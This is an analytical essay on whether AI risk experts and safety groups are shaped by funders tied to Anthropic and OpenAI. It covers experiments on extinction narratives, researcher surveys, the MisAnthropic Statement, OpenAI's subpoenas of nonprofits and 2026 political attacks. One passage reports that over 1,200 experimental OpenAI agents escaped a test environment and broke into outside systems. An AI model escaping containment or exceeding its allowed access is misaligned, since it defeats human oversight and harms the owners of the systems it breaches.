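*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants (February 2024), the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons (May), and the third had 4,800 Americans (June). Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants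 then rated AI's risks and benefits. They judged what AI was capable of causing in the first experiment, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter in the second, and all three in the third.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

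| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
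| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck. Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only clearly significant one is an increase in concern. The one negative effect, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, just missed the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. It did not reappear in the larger third study. Based on that study's figures, any true fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

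This is good evidence against the idea that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias or job losses. In every group of the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. But the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, and they could worry about both problems, whereas a Senate committee with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

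The experiments don't address the version of the claim made by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that AGI-focused work receives far more money than work on everyday harms from AI. She also estimated that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety. That is well short of a majority, but it could still be much more than the field's share of AI researchers. A proper test of Ahmed's claim would track grants, hearings and news coverage over time to see whether present harms received less money and attention as extinction received more.

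### How the AI safety community recruits and argues

Ahmed also led the most relevant study of whether AI safety is a closed world, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), published in the same issue of First Monday as the TESCREAL paper. It examined how a group with shared values produces and spreads what it regards as knowledge, looking at four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

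They found that building the community and producing the research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who is curious about ethics. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career in AI safety and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At almost every step, people who share the same basic outlook advise her or judge what counts as good work.

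Money helped this system to grow. Ahmed and her colleagues began the project in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was spending his cryptocurrency fortune on it through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a break from teaching, and that they thought of the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. She had wondered whether the community would survive the next year, but it kept growing after FTX collapsed and the fund closed. This suggests that members weren't just saying what Bankman-Fried wanted to hear, though money may still have mattered, since other donors remained.

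Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, AI safety researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says that people in the field often speak as if "safety" covered only some of the work that reduces harm from AI, which would exclude people who work on discrimination or misinformation.

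Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe this one community in depth and did not systematically compare it with others. Their study therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics, whose researchers also collaborate mainly with one another. Burrell and her co-editor Jacob Metcalf told Hendrix that contributors to the First Monday issue had peer-reviewed one another's papers, and that some of the papers had struggled elsewhere because reviewers found them too negative or too sweeping. That is a reason to read the issue's more general claims with care, and the same caution applies when AI safety researchers review their friends' papers.

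How a community treats disagreement is better evidence of capture than how tightly knit it is. Some researchers who have criticised the study of existential risk from within say that colleagues demanded far more proof from them than from people with more orthodox views. But the field's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has paid people to challenge its views. Its *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions to a contest for ideas that could change the funder's views about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The funder also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the results of a forecasting tournament that it had not specifically funded. Ahmed and colleagues say prize contests help hold the community together, and this one may have done that too, but a community that only wanted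 agreement would have little reason to run it.

### Capture or self-selection?

Ahmed and colleagues' imaginary student may have learned to fear AI from the community, or she may have sought out like-minded people because she was already worried. In either case, we would expect people in AI safety jobs to agree with one another and with their funders, so agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

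A better test would follow applicants to a programme such as Horizon's fellowship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of successful applicants think AI could cause a catastrophe when they apply, and 80% think so two years later. Among applicants who narrowly missed a place, the share rises from 75% to 78% over the same period. Three points of the fellows' five-point rise would then probably have happened without the programme, perhaps because of news about AI, so the programme would have changed the minds of only about 2% of fellows. Nearly all the agreement among them would come from who applied and whom the programme chose.

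Without such data, timing is the next best guide. Hendrycks signed warnings about extinction before Gray Swan launched, and RAND's Jeff Alstott was circulating a licensing plan in the same month that Open Philanthropy made its first grant for RAND's AI work. Both cases look more like self-selection. So does the departure from longtermism of Torres, who told the Truthdig audience that it followed wider reading, a closer look at the philosophy of population size, and the history of utopian movements that turned violent. If the community tightly controlled what its members thought, fewer of them would leave because of what they read, though one departure is weak evidence.

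Self-selection is less damning than capture, but it still makes a long list of signatures weaker evidence. If a field mostly attracts people who already accept its main conclusion, their agreement partly reflects who joined. Legislators can correct for this by asking people who had no reason to join, including AI researchers who don't study its risks. In one survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

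### The left-wing critics of 2026

Effective altruism returned to the news in September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking it and writers on the left took the chance to attack it too. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote about a "blood feud" between the movement and the White House but sympathized with neither. According to the article's subtitle, Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves."

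Gebru had similarly called the bundle a secular religion in the Truthdig conversation. She said it suits billionaires because it tells them to save humanity in the future instead of giving up their wealth or treating their workers better now. This is a plausible explanation of why some rich people like the philosophy. It explains Silicon Valley as a whole less well, since Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are backing the political campaign against many of the rules that effective altruists want.

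In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that a movement that claims to care about distant strangers increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists. Outsiders could check this charge, and it would be useful for every large funder to publish the share of its grants that goes to the movement's own organisations. A high share would support Ahmed and colleagues' picture of a community that reproduces itself, although a funder who cares about a small field will inevitably fund many of the same people.

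Other critics use religious language. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes of "cult-like beliefs" behind AGI and notes that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the promise of such technology. She is right that investors should question that promise. But she describes AGI as a sentient and all-powerful being, while OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone can expect such systems without believing in a sentient, all-powerful being. Torres goes further and calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

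These critics have funders and interests too. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. None of these donors obviously profits if the public dismisses extinction risk, but they prioritize social justice. Their money amplifies researchers who share that priority, much as Moskovitz's amplifies people who fear catastrophe.

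Torres has a smaller but more personal stake. In the September 2026 post about Anthropic, Torres asked readers for 97 more paid subscriptions to cover the year's bills. Two months later, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence newly elected progressives in Congress, and invited potential funders to get in touch. Torres now has a financial reason to keep raising alarm about TESCREAL, and discloses it in the same posts.

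## Do outside experts depend on money from the AI companies?

Outside AI risk experts are linked financially to the AI companies mainly through their donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, went to work for Anthropic. Some critics say that outside groups promote rules that would help Anthropic, and others say that the groups go easy on Anthropic for fear of losing money. There is little evidence that the groups serve Anthropic. It's more plausible that some of them hold back criticism, but nobody has tested this properly.

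### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

The oldest of these ties is to OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy got no shares and could not profit from OpenAI's later success. But the board seat gave it a good deal of formal power, since Karnofsky was one of only four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018.

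The blogger Ben Hoffman objected at the time in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was mainly gaining an endorsement, because the grant showed everyone that a funder worried about AI risk approved of the company. It is hard to say whether Karnofsky's seat made OpenAI any safer. An anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Karnofsky had encouraged other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that a single director's influence is difficult to establish.

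Karnofsky also had a personal conflict. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. By disclosing this at the time, Open Philanthropy did better than Hendrycks did when he testified for SB 1047. But it was still recommending its largest AI grant to the organization where Karnofsky's future brother-in-law worked. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei launched Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president.

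### Who owns Anthropic shares?

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round. The announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of the others, but did not say how much each invested. Tallinn has defended such investments as a way to displace investors who care less about safety. He also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute and finances grants to many other safety groups, and his grantees want governments to regulate a company in which he has a stake.

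Moskovitz has partly dealt with his own conflict. Press reports in 2025 said that he had moved Anthropic shares then worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, so that any gain would go to charity. This removes most of his personal reason to want Anthropic to do well, but the people he funds still have one. If the vehicle ends up paying for AI safety work, a new law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would cost future grantees $50 million on a $500 million stake, more than all the grants that Horizon recorded from 2022 to 2024.

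Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*, in a copy saved that July, still listed him among the grantmaker's leaders, alongside Moskovitz and Tuna. If the entry was up to date, an Anthropic employee married to the company's president was helping to govern the main funder of groups that assess Anthropic. At a minimum, he should have recused himself from every decision that affected the company, but that would be hard because so many AI safety grants affect it in some way.

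Much more money may be coming. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, counts $5.9 billion already spent by donors tied to effective altruism and Anthropic, and another $37.8 billion publicly committed.

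The group's title is misleading if readers take it as a budget for AI advocacy. Most of the money already spent is probably Moskovitz and Tuna's giving to all causes, including malaria prevention. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the New York Post's use of the figures deceptive. The pledges could also shrink if Anthropic's share price falls, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. But even a small part of the total would transform the field. If 1% of the $37.8 billion reached AI safety groups each year, they would receive $378 million annually, more than twelve times what Horizon took in over three years.

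A group may depend on Anthropic's employees before it receives any money from them. A director who expects them to become the field's biggest donors has a reason to stay on good terms with them now, and that reason won't appear in tax filings.

Money linked to OpenAI poses the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that OpenAI grew out of, has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" (technical work to reduce AI's risks). It has also set aside $50 million for community nonprofits and similar groups. Experts who hope for a share of either sum have a reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI.

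### Do outside groups work for Anthropic?

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the best-known version of this charge, though he aimed it at Anthropic rather than at outside experts. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for state laws that hurt start-ups. A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with under $500 million in annual revenue.

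In September 2026 the Washington Examiner extended the charge to outside groups. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. The article also covered fellows of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporters in established newsrooms. Four days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), called METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, then reported critics' warning that safety rules are meant to sideline companies that favour open-source models.

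Tarbell's funding partly supports Crozier's charge, if "allies" means investors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, among Tarbell's donors. Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) records one grant of $816,000 from Open Philanthropy in November 2024. The money behind two of these funders comes largely from early investors in Anthropic.

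Anthropic isn't on the Field Guide's list, however, and neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn needs Anthropic's permission to give money away. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism does have a point of view. In an appeal for $6.4 million, it wrote that it wants every major newsroom to have reporters who understand the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI. It has also looked for applicants who were already concerned about those risks, which Horizon says it does not do. This makes Tarbell's fellows more likely to write about catastrophe, but not more likely to spare Anthropic, which is building the technology they worry about. A researcher could check this by comparing fellows' stories about Anthropic with their stories about OpenAI, then making the same comparison for colleagues in the same newsrooms whom Tarbell doesn't pay.

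Another test is whether outside experts side with a company when it wants something they dislike. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft only put the company's published proposals into legislative language. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has warned about AI risk for years, rejected this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He thought that even circulating such a weak opening offer was a bad sign. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which the AI industry's lobbyists generally want and most safety groups oppose.

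Anthropic pays some advocates directly. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) reported a $20 million gift in February 2026. Groups that take such money have a clear conflict of interest whenever they discuss the company, but that doesn't mean everyone who wants AI regulated has the same conflict.

### "AI safety is not a corporate plot"

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had defended SB 1047, replied to the wider theory in October 2026 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026). He describes several versions of the theory, in which AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, because it distracts people from present harms, or because it will lead governments to restrict AI to a few well-connected firms. He calls all of these "clearly false" and makes three arguments.

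Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that companies might race one another and neglect safety. This timing is good evidence that he did not invent the danger to sell a product. But a sincere belief can become commercially useful later, and someone who fears AI may still prefer rules that suit his own company.

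Alexander also thinks such a plot would be very stupid. His argument has some merit, since a government that believes AI could kill everyone might restrict Anthropic along with its rivals. But it works better against a grand conspiracy than against ordinary lobbying, in which a company that expects some regulation tries to shape it.

Alexander's most important argument for outside experts is that people with no company to protect are just as worried. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is an overstatement because Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years before resigning to give his warnings.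 Alexander also has a small interest of his own, because his grant programme, ACX Grants, helps fund Tarbell.

### What 1,580 AI researchers said

Individual examples can't show how common a view is, so Alexander relies on a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran with colleagues in 2024. By his account, 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences took part, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

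Alexander gives no response rate, but the previous year's survey used much the same method and is a useful guide. AI Impacts sent that survey to 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023, offered payment, and received 2,778 replies, a rate of 15% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each participant saw one of three differently worded questions about the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Between 41.2% and 51.4% put it above 10%, depending on the wording.

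For one of the question's three wordings, answered by 1,321 people, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that worry is unevenly spread, with a minority giving very high numbers and many giving low ones. This disagreement is lost when people refer to "what AI researchers think".

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI had a response rate of 15%, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a Harvard event that shows how large such an effect can be. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of extinction risk, and their mean estimate before it began was 50.5%. The survey should suffer much less from this because its name does not mention danger. Grace and colleagues also checked the 2023 replies for participation bias and found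 that most groups had responded at similar rates. However, that check covers characteristics such as where people work, and can't directly measure the opinions of people who never answered.

If worried researchers are *r* times as likely to reply as the rest, the bias makes the odds that a respondent is worried *r* times the odds for the whole field. If half of the respondents are worried, their odds are one to one, so the odds for the whole field are one to *r*, and the true share of worried researchers is 1/(1 + *r*).

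| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | Share of the whole field that is worried |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 33% |
| Three times as likely | 25% |
| Ten times as likely | 9% |

If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, which would be a surprisingly large bias for a survey about AI progress, a quarter of the field would still be worried. Even if everyone who ignored the 2023 survey was unconcerned, the worried respondents would still be 6% to 8% of the people contacted, or more than a thousand researchers.

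The survey therefore answers Alexander's main question fairly well. People who don't work for AI companies are also seriously concerned about extinction, and this concern is too common for company payrolls to explain. It also predates Anthropic. In Grace's first survey, in 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, which suggests that unease has spread to policy.

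An academic without a company affiliation may still have a company's research grant or hope for a job there. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose donors also fund many of the experts the AI Impacts survey seems to vindicate. That is a reason for another team to repeat the survey, although its published method makes it easier to check than most claims about AI risk.

Insiders and outsiders also disagree about some things. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. On this point, people inside the companies may be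 more alarmed than people outside, either because they have seen more or because they have more reason to believe in their own products.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

A survey of individual researchers can't show whether particular organisations keep quiet about Anthropic. The best evidence on that comes from *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open attack on the company that about 90 people published on November 18, 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. They wrote that the company warns of self-improving AI but "races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

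In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety says that it "joined" a coalition. This understates its role, because the statement's contact addresses belong to the Center and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names it as the organiser. Constantin also reports the Center's more specific complaints that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for handling more dangerous models) in February 2026, and that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

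The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI, PauseAI and the Midas Project. Émile Torres also signed, as did several people Torres considers part of the TESCREAL movement. This list of signatories is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups work for Anthropic. The statement also accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", an accusation similar to one Sacks had made a year earlier.

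It also counts against the claim that money from Anthropic's investors buys silence. Tegmark and Aguirre attacked a company whose first funding round was led by their fellow director Tallinn. The Center may have taken a bigger risk, since it has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz, according to *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile newsletter article from The Dossier. The next day, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went further than the statement. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username, So8res (2026), he called the company's communications "slimy" and argued that its leaders do not behave as if they believed their own warnings.

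Some signatories have their own conflicts of interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-source models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, but the list gives only his position at the Center. He declined equity in xAI, so he had no obvious financial reason to hurt Anthropic's share sale, but he should still have mentioned the tie in a statement that singles out Anthropic.

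### Who didn't sign, and why?

Hendrycks has said that some groups agreed with the statement in private but would not sign it. If this is true, it's the most direct evidence that outside experts hold back. But he was the organiser, and organisers like to think they have more support than it seems. A group might also have agreed that Anthropic had broken promises but objected to the word "reckless", or to a campaign timed to disrupt a share sale.

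The pattern of signatures gives his remark some support. The Future of Life Institute can fund itself from its endowment, and groups such as PauseAI want all the companies to stop, so they have little to lose by upsetting Anthropic. Nobody signed on behalf of Horizon, RAND, METR or Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047. There are innocent explanations for each. Research institutes rarely sign campaign statements, and Horizon says it does not pursue policy goals. An evaluator like METR needs access to Anthropic's models to do its work, which is a form of dependence even if no money changes hands. Others may think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that weakening it would make things worse.

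An anonymous survey of staff at these groups could separate fear from honest disagreement. A well-known method, the list experiment, protects people who would be afraid to answer directly. Half of the staff see three harmless statements about their workplace and report only how many are true. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, such as "We have softened criticism of Anthropic to protect our funding." Suppose the first half report an average of 1.40 true statements and the second half 1.65. About 25% of staff would then believe that their employer had softened criticism to protect its funding, and no individual would have had to admit it. The groups are small, so the survey would have to cover many of them at once, and it could not identify which ones had done this.

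## How did attacks on experts' funding become a political campaign in 2025 and 2026?

Until autumn 2025, the people attacking AI risk experts over their funding were mostly journalists, academics and investors, who could embarrass an organisation but not compel it to do anything. Then OpenAI used court subpoenas to demand its critics' donor records. In September 2026, senior Trump administration officials joined the attacks after an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off weeks of news about AI risk. Each side now accuses the other of running a coordinated campaign. Reporters and activists have documented many grants, past jobs and political ties, but they have much less evidence that anyone planned these events.

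In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and nonprofits revealed that OpenAI suspected them of working with Elon Musk. Sacks and OpenAI both treated safety advocacy as cover for a company's commercial interests, though they suspected different companies.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk had sued OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. In an American lawsuit, each party can subpoena outsiders for documents that may be relevant, and by August 2025 OpenAI was sending subpoenas to groups that had criticised its plans. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October 20. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Encode and The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

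A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with legal papers as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin had been working on SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he waited to speak publicly until Governor Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow it.

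Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by posting the list of nine requests. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted them in full in *OpenAI #15*.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | Limited to Musk or other named parties? |
| --- | --- |
| Musk's part in founding Encode, and any donations from him | Yes |
| Contact with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
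| Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No |
| All of Encode's donors, with amounts and dates | No |
| OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |

Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed Encode because it had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its own funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Kwon described subpoenas as routine in litigation and denied that this one had anything to do with opposing SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project because it had campaigned against the restructuring that Musk was also fighting.

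Encode answered that it would not hand over any documents, since Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to this objection. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and the deadline for gathering evidence then passed. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything.

The court was already losing patience with OpenAI's requests for evidence. In August 2025, a judge who had let the company look into Musk's attempt to buy it wrote that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was pursuing. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge then blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it, ruling that they must wait. That ruling covered some of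 the same ground as the nonprofits' subpoenas, but it did not address whether OpenAI could demand a charity's donor list. The lawsuit reached a jury in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

### Did OpenAI have good reason to ask?

OpenAI had some grounds to suspect Musk's involvement. He was trying to stop the restructuring, and Encode had taken $250,000 in 2024 from the Future of Life Institute, whose first research grants Musk had funded. But by 2024 the Institute had relied on Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift for three years, and the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Johnston told Field that if Musk was behind the Midas Project, he was being "very thrifty". Its tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

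Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, later gave a broader reason that is easier to defend. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held equity in its competitors. Encode appears to have such a backer. It is supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. A legislator weighing Encode's views on OpenAI would want to know that. However, Anthropic has little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and a subpoena would have given the information to OpenAI instead of the public.

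The request about SB 53 is the hardest to justify. Encode's correspondence would have shown OpenAI which legislators, students and former employees had helped with a bill that OpenAI was trying to change. Kwon denied that the company had opposed the bill, but it had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted the largest companies. Kwon also argued that lawyers always ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. They often do, but OpenAI made a similar demand of another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. The request about SB 1047 has a thin link to Musk, who had endorsed that bill.

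It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but the subpoenas were costly for the people who got them. Calvin said free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A legal bill of $20,000 would have consumed more than a quarter of The Midas Project's income. Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

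Some of the strongest criticism of OpenAI came from its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The dispute stayed fairly specialised until September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had previously spent about three years at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with human survival. By late September, his thread had 173 million views.

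In July, OpenAI had already disclosed that more than 1,200 of its experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on the government to slow the automation of AI research. After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace development.

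Within two days, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, raised suspicion about Coxon's motives by noting that his warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon told Axios that he would not profit from a rise in Anthropic's share price because he had left before any of his shares vested. If he kept any shares from his years at OpenAI, a slowdown in AI development would probably make them worth less.

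He does have a career interest. He told TIME that he hoped to do public communication like that of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and fame will help him do that. This interest is much weaker than a large shareholding, and he stated it openly.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration responded the following week. On Monday, September 14, President Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it.

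Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants rules that could weaken the United States against its competitors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

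These accusations aren't very consistent with each other. A hoax is a deliberate deception, whereas Michael described people who sincerely hold a dangerous belief. Sacks's phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", a term for arms makers and officials who gain from the threat of war. Staff at safety groups do owe their jobs to concern about AI, but their main donors hold shares in AI companies and could lose money if governments slowed the industry down. Sacks's worry about competition with China is a separate argument, and its strength doesn't depend on whether safety groups have donors.

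Officials also had political reasons to focus on the movement. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Effective altruists were a convenient target because 70% of those surveyed in 2024 were left-leaning and some have supported open borders. Attacking them let officials reject calls for a slowdown without saying much about the July breach, which OpenAI itself had disclosed.

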